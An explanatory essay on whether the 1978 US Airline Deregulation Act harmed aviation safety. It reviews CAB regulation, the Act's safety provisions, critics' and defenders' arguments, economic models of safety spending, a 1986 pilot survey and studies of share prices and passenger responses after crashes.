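# Whether airline deregulation in 1978 affected aviation safety

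## What the 1978 Act changed and what it left in place

President Jimmy Carter signed the *Airline Deregulation Act* on 24 October 1978. Over the next six years, it dismantled the U.S. government's economic regulation of airlines, meaning its control of fares, routes and entry into the business. Federal safety rules on aircraft, crews, maintenance and operations stayed in force, and the government continued to enforce them. Pilots, economists and politicians have argued since the 1980s about whether safety suffered anyway, because airlines competing on price might spend less on it.

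### The Civil Aeronautics Board

Congress introduced economic regulation of airlines in 1938, during the Depression, when airline executives and officials wanted to end what they called destructive competition. It gave the job to the agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB). *How Airline Markets Work…or Do They?* (Borenstein and Rose, 2014) describes how the CAB used its two main powers, control of market entry and control of fares.

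The sixteen "trunk" airlines already flying in 1938 kept their routes, and the Civil Aeronautics Board never admitted another trunk airline. By the late 1970s mergers had reduced the sixteen to eleven, although traffic had grown by roughly 15 percent a year. The Heritage Foundation's *What Deregulation Has Meant for Airline Safety* (1986), a think-tank paper in favour of deregulation, reports that the Board rejected 79 applicants in a row between 1950 and 1974. A trunk airline that wanted to fly a rival's route had to show that it would not harm the rival. In 1958 a single airline carried at least 90 percent of the traffic on 23 of the 100 largest city pairs, and two airlines together carried that much on another 57. The Board also gave profitable new routes to financially weak airlines to keep them in business. *Airline Deregulation Is Working*, by Kaplan and Graham, who were economists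 on the Board's staff, says that the Board frequently did not even try to find out which airline could serve a route at the lowest cost.

The Board approved general fare increases and usually refused discounts. It had no formal cost standard for fares until an investigation from 1970 to 1974. The resulting formula set fares by distance, using average costs across the industry, a 12 percent return on capital and an assumption that planes flew 55 percent full.

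The law did not let the Board limit the number of flights, and this undid much of its work. Airlines could not compete on price, so they competed on frequency, meals and new aircraft. When the Board raised fares to restore profits, airlines added flights, the planes flew emptier, and costs rose to match the new fares. By the early 1970s the average plane was less than half full. The Board may have unintentionally helped safety by refusing to let airlines with older, slower aircraft charge less than rivals with new ones, because this pushed the whole industry to replace its aircraft quickly.

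### Why Congress turned against it

The Board had no authority over flights inside a single state, so its critics could compare fares on those flights with the fares it regulated. In 1975 Senator Edward Kennedy held hearings, which the law professor Stephen Breyer organised, on whether CAB fares were too high. Bailey, who later sat on the Board, describes the main comparison in *Air Transportation Deregulation*. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which flew only within California, charged $18.75 for the 338 miles between San Francisco and Los Angeles. Airlines under the CAB charged $41.67 for the 399 miles between Boston and Washington. Both routes carried a little over 900,000 passengers. Pacific Southwest put 158 seats in a Boeing 727-200 and filled 60 percent of them, or about 95 a flight. American Airlines put in 121 and filled 55 percent, or about 67. When asked at the hearings to explain the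 fare gap, which was $20 or $30 on most routes, the airlines' trade association could account for only about $6 of it.

High inflation made cheaper travel an attractive cause, and the Board began to relax its rules before Congress acted. In 1976, under its chairman John Robson, it approved discount fares and more charter flights. Alfred Kahn, an economist who became chairman in 1977, went further. Under him, the Board told airlines to "show cause" why it should not allow deep discounts on a share of their seats, or open under-used airports such as Newark and Baltimore to any airline that wanted to serve them. In November 1977 Congress deregulated air cargo. Federal Express, which had been limited to very small jets, immediately began buying freighters seven times as large. The chaos that opponents had predicted did not occur.

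Fare discounting had begun by 1976, and some fare control lasted until 1983. These dates matter when measuring deregulation's effect on safety, because studies often treat 1978 as the line between "before" and "after".

### What the Act did

Until 1978 an applicant had to show that the public convenience and necessity *required* a new service. Congress changed the test for domestic routes to whether the service was *consistent with* the public convenience and necessity, and moved the burden of proof to objectors. In each year from 1979 to 1981, an established airline could also claim one new route and protect one of its own routes from such claims. The Board could refuse a claim only if it found the airline unfit to fly the route.

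The Act stopped the Board from rejecting a fare as too low or too high if it fell within a zone from 50 percent below a standard level to 5 percent above it. The standard was the fare of 1 July 1977, which the Board adjusted at least twice a year for changes in costs. The zone did not cover predatory cuts, or increases by an airline that carried 70 percent or more of a route's passengers. The remaining controls then expired in stages.

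| Date in the Act | What ended |
|---|---|
| 31 December 1981 | The Board's power to judge whether a new domestic service suited the public convenience and necessity |
| 1 January 1983 | The Board's power over domestic fares |
| 1 January 1985 | The Board itself |

Small towns had feared that airlines would abandon them, so the Act guaranteed them air service for ten years. For each eligible town outside Alaska, the Board had to set a minimum of at least two round trips a day, five days a week, or the 1977 level if that was lower. An airline had to give notice before dropping below the minimum. If no other airline would fly the route without a subsidy, the government would pay one to do it, and the Board could order the existing airline to stay until it found a replacement. Congress has extended the subsidy long past the original ten years.

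Much of this flying was bound to pass to commuter airlines, which fly small aircraft on short routes, because the Act exempted airlines whose planes had fewer than 56 seats from needing a route certificate. Congress therefore required safety standards for commuter airlines to be as close as feasible to those for large airlines. This requirement is related to the 1978 rewrite of the commuter rules.

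### What the Act says about safety

The Act opens with a list of things the Board had to weigh in every decision. The first is "the assignment and maintenance of safety as the highest priority in air commerce," the second is preventing any deterioration in established safety procedures, and the fourth is "maximum reliance on competitive market forces." The safety wording is still law. It is now in the U.S. Code's *Policy* section on air commerce and applies to the Secretary of Transportation, whose department took over the Board's remaining duties.

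In a separate section, Congress declared that it intended "no diminution of the high standard of safety" that American aviation had reached by 1978. It required the Secretary to review the safety rules and inspection procedures for every class of airline by July 1979 and, from January 1980, to report each year on how far deregulation had affected safety in the past year or would affect it in the next. Each report had to cover accidents, incidents, violations and changes in how airlines operated, assess whether the rules still suited those changes, and advise on the number of inspectors.

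The requirement to assess the Act's effect on safety was unusual for a deregulation law and hard to carry out. A yearly count of accidents records how many happened. Working out how many of them the Act caused also requires knowing what would have happened to safety without it, and no government statistic contains that.

### Who kept which job

Three bodies share the work that remained. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes the safety rules, certifies aircraft, crews and airlines, inspects them, and runs air traffic control. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents and recommends changes, but it makes no rules. In autumn 1986, for example, it called for more pilot training and better cockpit equipment on commuter airlines. The Heritage Foundation noted that the decision then lay with the Department of Transportation, which oversees the FAA.

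The department holds the third job, the one piece of the old entry control that survived. An airline must still prove that it is "fit, willing, and able" to provide its service and to obey the rules. Congress left the burden of proving fitness on the applicant, but shifted the burden on public need to the objectors. It also made fitness a continuing requirement, so an airline could lose its authority after it had started flying. A new airline therefore needs an operating certificate from the FAA and a finding of fitness from the department, which in practice looks at the airline's managers, money and compliance record.

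### Separate in law, linked in practice

Lawmakers could end the CAB's regulation of airlines and keep the FAA's because the two agencies regulated different things. The CAB decided which airlines could sell seats on a route, such as Boston to Washington, and at what price, while the FAA decides what condition planes must be in and how many hours pilots may fly.

But airlines pay for safety out of fares, including mechanics' time, spare parts, simulators and new aircraft, and FAA rules set only a minimum. An airline can train pilots for longer than the rules require, or replace a part before it has to. Under the CAB, an airline ran little risk in doing so, because a rival with lower maintenance costs could not use them to undercut its fares. Deregulation allowed rivals to do this, so spending above the minimum could shrink without any change in the safety rules. Economic regulation also affected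 the risks that safety rules had to address, because it determined how many airlines were inexperienced, how many planes converged on the same airport, and whether a small town got a jet or a propeller plane.

The CAB's high fares did not produce high profits, because airlines spent the extra revenue on more flights, so it is unclear how much of the money went to maintenance. Borenstein and Rose see little evidence that economic and safety regulation interacted significantly. The studies they cite for this date from 1990 to 1993, and Rose wrote two of them.

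### What followed

Borenstein and Rose count 47 new airlines that had joined the 23 established jet operators by 1984. Only seven of the airlines that began interstate service in those years were still flying in 1990. Mergers peaked in the mid-1980s and returned after the financial crisis of 2008. Bankruptcy became routine even for the largest airlines. Of the six that each carried at least 5 percent of domestic traffic in 2011, only Southwest had never filed for it. Most bankrupt airlines kept flying while they reorganised or merged. The survivors rebuilt their networks around hubs, large airports where passengers change planes. The number of domestic flights nearly doubled between 1984 and 2011. Airlines also filled more of their seats, from under 50 percent at the low point before deregulation to over 60 percent in the mid-1980s and 83 percent in 2011.

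Fares also fell, but it is hard to tell how much of the fall deregulation caused. After inflation, the average price of flying one mile dropped by 2.0 percent a year in the decade after 1978, compared with 2.1 percent a year in the decade before, when traffic grew faster. A better test compares actual fares with those the CAB's formula would have produced. Passengers in 2011 paid about 26 percent less than they would have under the formula, but this gain disappears if one assumes that a surviving CAB would have let airlines fill their planes and pass on the savings. It is also hard to isolate deregulation's effect on safety, because accident rates were already falling before 1978.

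Economic deregulation is still disputed. In *Flying Doesn’t Have to Be This Miserable*, Sitaraman (2026) points to high fares, baggage fees and worsening service in smaller cities, and wants the government to regulate airlines as essential infrastructure again.

### How to count risk

Official safety figures are split into two groups according to which part of the FAA rulebook an airline operates under. Part 121 contains the stricter rules for large airlines, and Part 135 contains the lighter rules that long covered commuter airlines. Savage (1999), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety in the United States*, places the dividing line at 30 seats from 1978 and at 10 seats from 1997. As commuter airlines bought bigger aircraft, they moved into Part 121 and their accidents were counted there, so the two groups do not exactly separate large airlines from commuter airlines.

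In these figures, an accident is an event that involves death, serious injury or substantial damage to the aircraft. An incident is a reported hazard with none of those outcomes. Researchers often prefer to count accidents rather than deaths because deaths vary so much from year to year. The large scheduled airlines, for example, had four deaths in 1984 and 197 in 1985.

Accident and death counts have to be divided by the amount of flying before they can be compared. Most crashes happen during take-off or landing, so a 2,000-mile flight is not much more dangerous than a 200-mile one. For this reason, accidents per departure is the usual measure for comparing airlines or periods. Deaths per passenger boarded comes closest to what a traveller wants to know before a flight. Deaths per passenger mile allows a comparison with driving, but it makes flying look safer whenever trips get longer.

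Longer trips lower the death rate per passenger mile even if flights become no safer. Savage reports that the average air journey grew from 825 to 990 miles between 1978 and the mid-1990s. If the risk had stayed constant at, say, one death for every 10 million passengers who boarded, the longer trips alone would have cut the rate from one death per 8.25 billion passenger miles to one per 9.9 billion, a fall of one sixth.

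For Part 121 airlines, deaths per passenger mile in the mid-1990s were about half what they had been in 1980, so longer trips explain only some of the improvement. Accidents per departure hardly changed over the same years. Defenders and critics of deregulation can therefore both cite accurate figures about the same flights.

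## The case that competition eroded safety

Critics of the 1978 Act argue that price competition gave airlines a reason to spend less on safety, and that passengers had no way of noticing. John Nance, a pilot and lawyer, made the best-known version of this argument in *Blind Trust*, first published in 1986. He argues that deregulation let in low-cost carriers whose managers wanted profits and knew little about running a safe airline. He says their fares pressed the established airlines to lower their own costs and standards, and an overwhelmed FAA did not stop them. *Airline Safety*, a Heritage Foundation rebuttal (Gattuso 2013), quotes his charge that Congress had "inadvertently degraded airline safety" through haste and ignorance.

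Airline managers may have taken risks without knowing it. Savage's *Competition on the Basis of Safety?* uses an example from Nance's book, in which a vice president of maintenance is under pressure to find savings. The vice president can say how many dollars a particular cut would save but not how much risk it would add, so a request for savings is hard to refuse.

The accidents in Nance's book give this argument little support. He retells a dozen, and all but two happened before deregulation, as the airline pilot John Doherty pointed out in a hostile review, *Crashing for Dollars?* (*Reason*, 1986). Accidents from the CAB years can show how bad judgement leads to a crash, but not that deregulation made bad judgement more common. Nance responded to the good accident figures of the early 1980s by arguing that statistics did not settle the matter. He later credited Crew Resource Management,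 which trains pilots to communicate and work as a team, with keeping deregulation from killing thousands more people. If he is right, better training offset some of the harm from deregulation, so that harm does not show in the accident figures. But nobody can check this without separate estimates of the effects of the training and of deregulation.

Paul Stephen Dempsey, a law professor at the University of Denver, wrote in *The Empirical Results of Deregulation* (1988), a wider attack on deregulation, that the economic strain of price competition had "a deleterious effect upon carrier safety." Dempsey and Goetz added in *Airline Deregulation Mythology* (1992) that after more than 200 bankruptcies and 50 mergers, Americans were flying the oldest fleet in the developed world. The complaint has some merit, because the CAB's fare rules had pushed airlines to replace their aircraft quickly. But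 Savage notes that fuel prices fell after 1980, which would have justified keeping older, less fuel-efficient jets with or without deregulation.

Later books repeat the claim that competition eroded safety. *Collision Course*, by the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and a co-author, described ageing planes and skimping on inspections and repairs, according to Publishers Weekly. In *The Next Crash* (2014), Amy Fraher called deregulation "a horrible mistake" and argued, according to the same magazine's summary, that airlines had become complacent and regulators lax because deaths were rare.

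Two prominent advocates of renewed regulation today argue mostly on grounds other than safety. Sitaraman writes about fares, fees, lost service and the industry's stability. In *How to Think About Spirit's Failure—and the Airline Crisis* (2026), he argues that an industry whose companies survive only through mergers and bailouts is more like a public utility than a competitive market. William McGee, of the American Economic Liberties Project, argues that fares were already falling before 1978 and that passengers now get less for their money. His *U.S. Aviation Safety is Under Fire* (2025) does warn about safety, but it blames the Trump administration's treatment of the FAA and calls commercial flying by far the safest form of transport. An earlier book by McGee does allege unsafe maintenance, although a reviewer for *Reason* complained that it contained no accident data to support the charge.

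### Why passengers cannot reward safety

Passengers can compare fares, departure times and legroom before booking, but even safety professionals find it hard to estimate the chance of a crash. Savage explains that crashes are too rare to be used to rank ordinary airlines, and that many have such odd causes that passengers cannot tell whether to blame the airline or the weather. Figures on engine failures and pilot errors are hard to obtain and interpret, and airlines generally do not publish details of their training and maintenance. Good service is not a reliable guide either. One study that Savage cites found no link between complaints and safety at nine major U.S. airlines from 1991 to 1997, though a second study by the same researchers found one at 21 regional airlines.

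The industry considers it unseemly for an airline to advertise an unusually good safety record, and reminding people of crashes might reduce demand for every airline. An airline therefore cannot charge a higher fare for spending more on safety than its rivals, but it can quietly spend less and keep charging the same fare until a crash or scandal reveals it. In the extreme version of this theory, which economists take from George Akerlof's 1970 paper on used cars, every airline cuts safety to the cheapest level it can sustain.

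Savage does not think airlines have gone that far. Passengers may not be able to rank ordinary airlines by safety, but they can recognise and avoid a notorious one, and a very low fare may make them suspicious. They also fear crashes intensely. When psychologists asked people to rate 30 common risks, commercial aviation scored highest for dread, well above handguns and motorcycles. Airlines also lose some bookings after a crash. These pressures keep overall safety high, but they do little to stop one airline from becoming somewhat less safe than the rest.

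Passengers could not tell how safe an airline was under the CAB either, and an airline that skimped on maintenance could keep the savings. Deregulation added the risk that rivals spending less on maintenance would undercut a careful airline.

### What an airline saves and what it risks

Savage describes the airline's choice with a formula for the expected cost of safety on a single flight:

ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)D

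- **S** is the level of safety, meaning the probability that the flight does not crash, so 1 − S is the probability that it does.
- **e(S)** is what the airline spends per flight on prevention, such as training, maintenance and safety equipment. It rises with S, and each further improvement costs more than the last.
- **D** is what a typical crash costs the airline. It includes the aircraft, compensation, higher insurance premiums and lost future business.

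An airline's combined cost of prevention and crashes is lowest at the level of safety where a little more would cost exactly as much as it saves in expected crash losses. Below that level, improving safety cuts total costs, so even an airline that cared only about money would never choose to be less safe. Hidden quality can therefore lower an airline's safety to the cost-minimising level but no further. That level depends on D, so an airline that expects to escape part of the cost of a crash has a reason to choose less safety.

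A simplified version shows how large the effect could be. Let r be the risk of a crash per flight, which is 1 − S in Savage's formula, and let prevention cost k/r, where k is a constant, so that halving the risk doubles the bill. The airline's expected cost per flight is then k/r + rD. It is lowest where k/r² = D, which gives:

r = √(k/D)

The following figures are invented. If D is $400 million and k is $0.0001, the airline chooses a risk of one crash in 2 million flights. It spends $200 a flight on prevention and expects crashes to cost another $200 a flight on average.

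Suppose a crash causes a $400 million loss, but bankruptcy would let the airline escape three quarters of it. The airline then sets its safety spending as if the loss were $100 million. If the cost of prevention is inversely proportional to the crash risk, the airline cuts that spending from $200 to $100 a flight and accepts one crash in a million flights instead of one in two million. After counting its share of the added expected losses, the airline gains $50 a flight, while crash victims, creditors and others who bear the unpaid losses are $150 a flight worse off. The risk might not exactly double if prevention costs varied with risk in some other way.

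The airline saves money at once, but the extra crashes may take years to appear. At 100,000 flights a year, the airline in the example can expect a crash every ten years instead of every twenty. It still has about a 60 percent chance of going five years without one, down from nearly 80 percent. Its managers could easily take a clean record as proof that the cuts were harmless.

An enforced minimum safety standard would prevent this effect. If the FAA required precautions costing $200 a flight and checked that the airline took them, the prospect of bankruptcy would change who paid for a crash but not how likely it was. Without enforcement, the airline would have the same incentive as before.

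### Deliberate and accidental cuts

Savage distinguishes "avaricious" cheating, in which an airline knowingly provides less safety than passengers expect, from "involuntary" cheating, in which it does so through inexperience or ignorance. The usual motive for avaricious cheating is approaching bankruptcy, but he lists others. A struggling airline may hope that savings will keep it alive until business improves, or its managers may want to raise the share price, attract a buyer or prove that a merger has cut costs.

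The bankruptcy argument is less certain for airlines than the formula suggests. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, point out that other airlines usually buy a failing airline, and a crash lowers the price they will pay. Owners who hope to sell therefore have reason to avoid crashes, as well as to cut costs and make the accounts look better. For an airline losing money but not close to failure, theory does not settle whether safety should rise or fall.

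An airline can also cut safety spending too far because it does not know how that spending reduces crashes. Savage uses a common analogy from accident research, in which an airline's defences are slices of Swiss cheese with holes in different places. An accident happens only when the holes line up. Removing one defence saves money and usually has no visible effect, which is why Nance's vice president finds it hard to justify keeping any particular one.

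New entrants face the same problem with less experience. They may intend to match established airlines on safety but spend too little on prevention, and regret it when crashes follow. However, Moses and Savage note that in some theories, a new airline may spend extra on safety to build a reputation.

### A stock of safety

By the late 1980s accident rates had not risen, and critics of deregulation had to explain why. Northwestern University held a conference on deregulation and safety in 1987, where Nance presented *Economic Deregulation's Unintended but Inevitable Impact on Airline Safety*. According to Oster (2012), critics there argued that airlines had built up a "stock" of safety by exceeding the legal requirements for years. They expected accidents to follow because airlines were using up that stock as they fell back to the legal minimum, and rapid growth was lowering the average experience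 of pilots and mechanics.

There was some evidence that airlines were putting less into safety. Moses and Savage cite the Flight Safety Foundation, an international body with no stake in bringing regulation back. It reported that the rush to hire after deregulation had considerably reduced pilots' average experience, particularly at commuter airlines and smaller jet airlines. But lower spending does not always make flying less safe. Newer twin-engine jets needed much less maintenance than older designs, and airlines may have overspent when the Civil Aeronautics Board protected them from price competition.

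Savage questions the idea of a "margin of safety" but accepts that accidents may lag behind cuts in training and maintenance. He thinks the United States was "lucky" that no airline on the point of closing had a major fatal crash in the early 1980s, a judgement based partly on informal conversations with people in the industry. A delay of several years between cuts and accidents is plausible, but the stock of pilots, mechanics and aircraft from 1978 cannot explain low accident rates decades later, when most of them had left service.

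### What pilots reported in 1986

The most detailed evidence of cost-cutting inside airlines comes from a survey that the Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, commissioned from a market research firm in June 1986. The union had 28,000 members, including 85 percent of the pilots who flew large commercial aircraft in the United States. Thirty-five percent of those surveyed replied, and Moses and Savage analysed 1,474 of the replies in *The Effect of Airline Pilot Characteristics on Perceptions of Job Safety Risks*.

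When asked whether deregulation had adversely affected safety, 54 percent of these pilots answered "greatly" and 44 percent "somewhat". In the full survey, nearly 70 percent partly blamed financial pressure, 60 percent the FAA and 40 percent inexperienced managers.

Ten percent of the pilots surveyed said they frequently came under pressure to fly in breach of the minimum equipment list, and another 40 percent said they sometimes did. The list sets out what equipment can be out of order before a plane must stay on the ground. About half said their aircraft had too many components with overdue or postponed maintenance. They were less worried about training, and 63 percent thought their airline's initial training was adequate.

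Moses and Savage then tested whether a pilot's employer made a difference. They sorted the pilots into 40 groups by airline and rank and compared each group's answers with the number of years its airline lost money between 1980 and 1985. They allowed for the airline's size and accident rate and the pilots' experience.

| Opinion | Increase for each extra year of losses |
|---|---|
| Deregulation has greatly affected safety | 2.7 percentage points |
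| Initial training is inadequate | 5.5 percentage points |
| The airworthiness of our aircraft has declined | 12 percentage points |

The airworthiness result implies a gap of almost 60 percentage points between an airline with no loss-making years and one with five. It also fits the critics' theory, since maintenance is an obvious place for an airline to look for quick savings.

The union had reasons to want bad results. Since deregulation, its members' working conditions had worsened, their pay had grown more slowly, and airlines had often put new pilots on lower pay scales. Non-union airlines had also entered the market. The union's history, Hopkins's *Flying the Line Volume II*, is subtitled "ALPA Battles Airline Deregulation". The union also helped to fund Moses and Savage's analysis. The survey's main question asked only about harm, and of two pilots with the same view, one could have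 answered "somewhat" and the other "greatly". Pilots who were less worried may also have been less likely to reply. A single survey in 1986 also cannot show whether captains were under less pressure in 1977.

Pilots at loss-making airlines may have been more critical because they resented their employers, which often demanded wage cuts. A bias shared by all the pilots would not explain the difference. Two large airlines with bitter labour disputes did badly in the survey, but another with a long history of unrest got the best ratings from its pilots. The answers about maintenance and equipment are therefore useful evidence that some airlines were under strain and cutting back, but weaker evidence that more crashes followed. The correlation between an airline's years of losses and its rate of accidents and incidents was only 0.37, so losses accounted for about 14 percent of the variation.

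## The case that safety did not suffer

Defenders of the 1978 Act agree that competition made airlines cut costs but deny that the cuts made flying more dangerous. Alfred Kahn, the former CAB chairman, wrote in an Econlib encyclopedia entry in the early 1990s that air travel was "unequivocally safer" than before, with accident rates 20 to 45 percent lower depending on the measure. He allowed that crowded skies and cost-cutting might have narrowed the margin of safety. But ending economic regulation, he wrote in *Deregulation* (1990), "is by no means synonymous with laissez faire." If the margin had narrowed, he wanted the government to spend more on enforcing safety rules, air traffic control and airports rather than control fares again.

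Kahn was defending his own work, and he was also a consultant to an economics firm, National Economic Research Associates. Two academic economists, McKenzie and Shughart, came to a similar view in *Deregulation and Air Travel Safety* (1987), although they write that they first expected deregulation to lead to more deaths. They reasoned that airlines that could not cut fares might have competed partly on safety, and once free to cut them might accept a slightly higher chance of an accident in order to offer slightly cheaper tickets. But when they analysed deaths on scheduled domestic flights from 1972 to 1986, they found no detectable effect. Yearly deaths in their data ranged from 7 to 460, so they could easily have missed a small effect.

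Their article appeared in *Regulation*, a magazine that the American Enterprise Institute then published and the Cato Institute later took over. Much of the popular case for deregulation's safety record comes from these two think tanks and the Heritage Foundation, all of which favour free markets. John Robson, Kahn's predecessor at the CAB, recalled in *Regulation* (1998) that supporters of the old system had predicted that safety would get worse. According to the Transportation Research Board, many people in the industry shared that fear, and most airlines opposed deregulation.

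Some defenders of deregulation overstate their case. In *20th Anniversary of Airline Deregulation* (1998), Thierer of the Heritage Foundation compared 3.5 fatal accidents a year after deregulation with an average of six a year from 1939 to 1978, a period that includes two decades of propeller airliners. Gattuso, also at Heritage, is more careful, conceding that safety improved at about the same pace before and after 1978 and that nobody can say what would have happened without the Act. In *Enhancing the Performance of the Deregulated Air Transportation System* (1989), the economists Steven Morrison and Clifford Winston likewise treated deregulation as only one of many influences on air travel. Defenders can reasonably claim that deregulation did no visible harm, but not that it made flying safer.

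### Where airlines found the savings

The safety rules stayed in force, and defenders argue that airlines could find other savings before they cut any precautions beyond the legal minimum. For instance, they could fill the planes that had flown half empty under the CAB. According to Kahn's figures, the average plane had 137 seats in 1977 and 153 in 1988, and airlines filled 52.6 percent of their seats in the decade before 1978 and 61 percent in the twelve years after. These figures imply that a typical flight went from about 72 passengers to about 93. An airline could spend as much as before on maintaining each plane and training its pilots and still charge less, because about 30 percent more passengers shared the cost.

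Airlines also saved on wages. In *Surprises of Airline Deregulation*, Kahn (1988) took the new airlines' much lower fares as proof that the established airlines' costs were "inflated behind the protective wall of regulation." He also admitted misjudging how rough the change would be. He had scoffed at the idea that airlines would rush into new markets without regard to how many rivals each market could support, but they did. The industry's average profit margin fell from 1.3 percent in 1970–77 to 0.1 percent in 1979–86. But its return on all invested capital did not fall, so Kahn denied that competition was depriving airlines of money to invest.

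The Heritage Foundation reported in 1986 that airlines' maintenance spending had grown more slowly than inflation since 1978. It attributed this to looser union work rules, newer aircraft, computers and airlines using each other's spare workshop capacity. It also cited two government-sponsored studies that found no link between an airline's finances and its maintenance spending. But spending figures alone don't show whether airlines became more efficient at maintenance or skimped on it.

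Mark Kennet traced the complete histories of 42 Pratt & Whitney jet engines at seven airlines, according to *Fear of Flying?* (Rose 1991), a review of the economic research. After deregulation the engines went longer between workshop visits but were no more likely to shut down. This is consistent with the airlines having dropped unnecessary work, although the sample is small and engines are only one part of a plane.

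It is harder to know how much safety the regulated fares had paid for. If passengers could judge safety, regulated airlines had a reason to compete on it, and price competition put that extra safety at risk. Otherwise, airlines would rather have spent the money on meals and extra flights, which customers notice, and deregulation took away little safety. It suits defenders of deregulation to assume that passengers could not judge safety in the CAB years, but their argument that customers punish unsafe airlines today depends on passengers being able to judge it, at least roughly.

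Some economists would accept a small decline in safety. Kahn believed that regulation had produced more quality than travellers wanted to pay for, and Moses and Savage consider what would follow if this were true of safety. Some passengers might have preferred a much cheaper ticket with slightly more risk, which the CAB in effect outlawed. Letting airlines sell such tickets could leave these passengers better off even if accidents rose. This argument works only if passengers know what risk they are accepting.

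### What an airline stands to lose

Gattuso makes the commercial argument that "no one makes money by putting passengers in danger." The Heritage Foundation's 1986 paper estimated that one fatal crash costs an airline hundreds of millions of dollars in claims and lost business. Defenders of deregulation often cite Air Florida, which closed after one of its planes hit the Potomac River in Washington in 1982, and ValuJet, which had to re-emerge as AirTran after a crash in the Everglades in 1996.

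Air Florida is a weak example because new airlines often failed without a crash. Rose cites a study of 19 jet airlines that entered the market after deregulation. Most had closed by 1991, but only three had a passenger death on a domestic flight between 1979 and 1986. ValuJet's new name suggests its reputation had suffered, but the business survived.

In *Airlines are Safer than Ever*, a commentary for the Brookings Institution, Crandall and Winston (2008) go further than Kahn and argue that the market disciplines airlines better than the FAA does. They reason that airlines know far more than the agency about the condition of their planes, and that a careless airline would lose passengers, employees and investors. They were responding to news that an FAA supervisor had let Southwest Airlines fly planes that were overdue for fuselage crack inspections. They noted that Southwest had never had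 a passenger death and was the most valuable U.S. airline on the stock market. However, Southwest had fallen behind on its inspections despite having that much to lose.

Insurers also have money at stake. In *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, written for Cato, McKenzie (1991) argues that insurers would have raised their prices if deregulation had made flying more dangerous. He reports that airlines paid 22 percent less for insurance than they would have without deregulation, and quotes Morrison and Winston's conclusion that insurers "perceive that deregulation has actually enhanced safety." Moses and Savage more cautiously describe Morrison and Winston's work on premiums as finding no sign of harm. The 22 percent figure depends on an estimate of what insurance would have cost under continued regulation, and premiums also vary with competition among insurers.

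Even if insurers judged the industry correctly, they might not have disciplined individual airlines. Moses and Savage note that insurers usually based premiums on the whole industry's record. An airline that cut its maintenance would then pay about the same as a careful rival, at least until it had a crash.

### Share prices after a crash

Economists have tried to measure the penalty for a crash with event studies, which compare an airline's share price just after the crash with the price expected from movements in the rest of the stock market. The difference is an estimate of how much future profit investors think the airline will lose because of the crash.

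In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Borenstein and Zimmerman studied 74 fatal accidents from 1962 to 1985. After the 62 with passengers on board, the airline's shares fell an average of 1.3 percent on the first trading day and 1.5 percent over two days. Rose puts the average loss at $12 million in 1990 dollars.

Mitchell and Maloney (1989), in *Crisis in the Cockpit?*, separated accidents by cause. After 34 crashes that involved pilot error, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6 percent in one day and 2.3 percent in two, a loss of $22 million to $31 million. After 22 crashes in which the airline was not at fault, shares fell about half as much. Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish only airlines that are to blame. Rose is not convinced, because the second estimate was too imprecise for a statistical test to show that the two groups differed.

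Insurance pays for most of the wreckage and legal claims, so the fall in share prices mainly reflects expected future losses. Insurers did charge careless airlines more, but only after a fatal crash. Mitchell and Maloney estimated that an airline at fault paid extra liability premiums over the next five years totaling about 90 percent of one year's premium before the crash. Including higher premiums for insuring its aircraft, the added cost averaged about $10 million, or a third to a half of the fall in share value.

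Borenstein and Zimmerman call the share losses quite small compared with the total cost of a crash to society. The losses are also small compared with the cost of prevention when spread over all an airline's flights. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that an airline expects one crash in 2 million flights. A loss of $31 million then averages $15.50 a flight. Halving the risk would save shareholders $7.75 a flight, so the share-price penalty alone would not justify a precaution that cost more than that. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, found large share-price movements after accidents but drew a similar conclusion about incentives. They attributed the movements to the use of airline shares as short-term investments, and did not think they gave airlines a direct motive to become safer.

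### Reputation or the regulator?

The largest penalty in this research fell on McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer of the DC-10. In May 1979 an American Airlines DC-10 crashed in Chicago and killed 273 people, the deadliest U.S. airline accident up to then. McDonnell Douglas lost about 10 percent of its stock-market value, or roughly $100 million, in four days, and another 10 percent when the FAA grounded every DC-10 indefinitely.

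Rose doubts that this shows the power of reputation. American's shares fell by 2 percent at first, too little to distinguish from chance, and then by 5.3 percent when the FAA announced the grounding. Shares in other airlines that flew DC-10s fell by 2.9 percent on that news, while those of airlines without DC-10s did not react. The grounding cost these companies money directly, and McDonnell Douglas might also have had to pay for an expensive redesign. Investors may have been reacting to what the FAA had done and might do next, in which case the episode is evidence for strong safety regulation.

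A second DC-10 crash, at Sioux City in 1989, had much less effect on McDonnell Douglas's share price. Early reports blamed the design of the plane's hydraulic system, but the shares fell by only 0.9 percent on the next trading day, when the whole market fell by 0.7 percent.

### How long passengers stay away

Passengers soon went back to the DC-10. A study of 18 routes in the six months before and after the 1979 crash found no systematic move away from the plane. After the 1989 crash, about one in three travellers who would normally have booked a DC-10 flight avoided it for the first two weeks. Within eight weeks, bookings had returned to within 10 percent of their earlier level.

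Borenstein and Zimmerman found that before deregulation, a crash had almost no effect on demand for the airline involved. For 13 accidents between 1978 and 1985, they estimated that the airline lost a total of 10 to 15 percent of one month's traffic, mostly within two months, but this estimate was barely distinguishable from zero. Passengers may have reacted more after deregulation because they had more airlines to choose from.

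Rose also points out that the results are inconsistent. The estimated traffic losses imply that each airline lost more than $100 million in revenue on average, far more than the fall in its share value. The airlines that lost the most revenue were not the ones whose shares fell furthest. Rivals gained almost no passengers, which would mean that most people who avoided the airline did not fly at all. Savage, on the other hand, notes that an airline may cut its fares after a crash and so hide part of the damage.

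The reaction may be stronger elsewhere. Savage cites a study of Taiwan from 1981 to 1999, which found that an airline lost about 22 percent of its monthly demand for two and a half months after a crash, or roughly half a month's traffic in total. Demand for other airlines also fell temporarily, by 5 percent.

Rose explains that even a perfect measurement of lost bookings would not show whether passengers would leave an airline that lowered its standards. They may stay loyal after a crash because they know that a careful airline can be unlucky, and they might still leave a careless one. Or they may stay because they cannot tell the two apart. Savage thinks that passengers can recognise only notorious airlines, and he points to some with very poor records that had to shrink or close. But he leaves open how an airline becomes notorious, and whether that takes a certain number of crashes.

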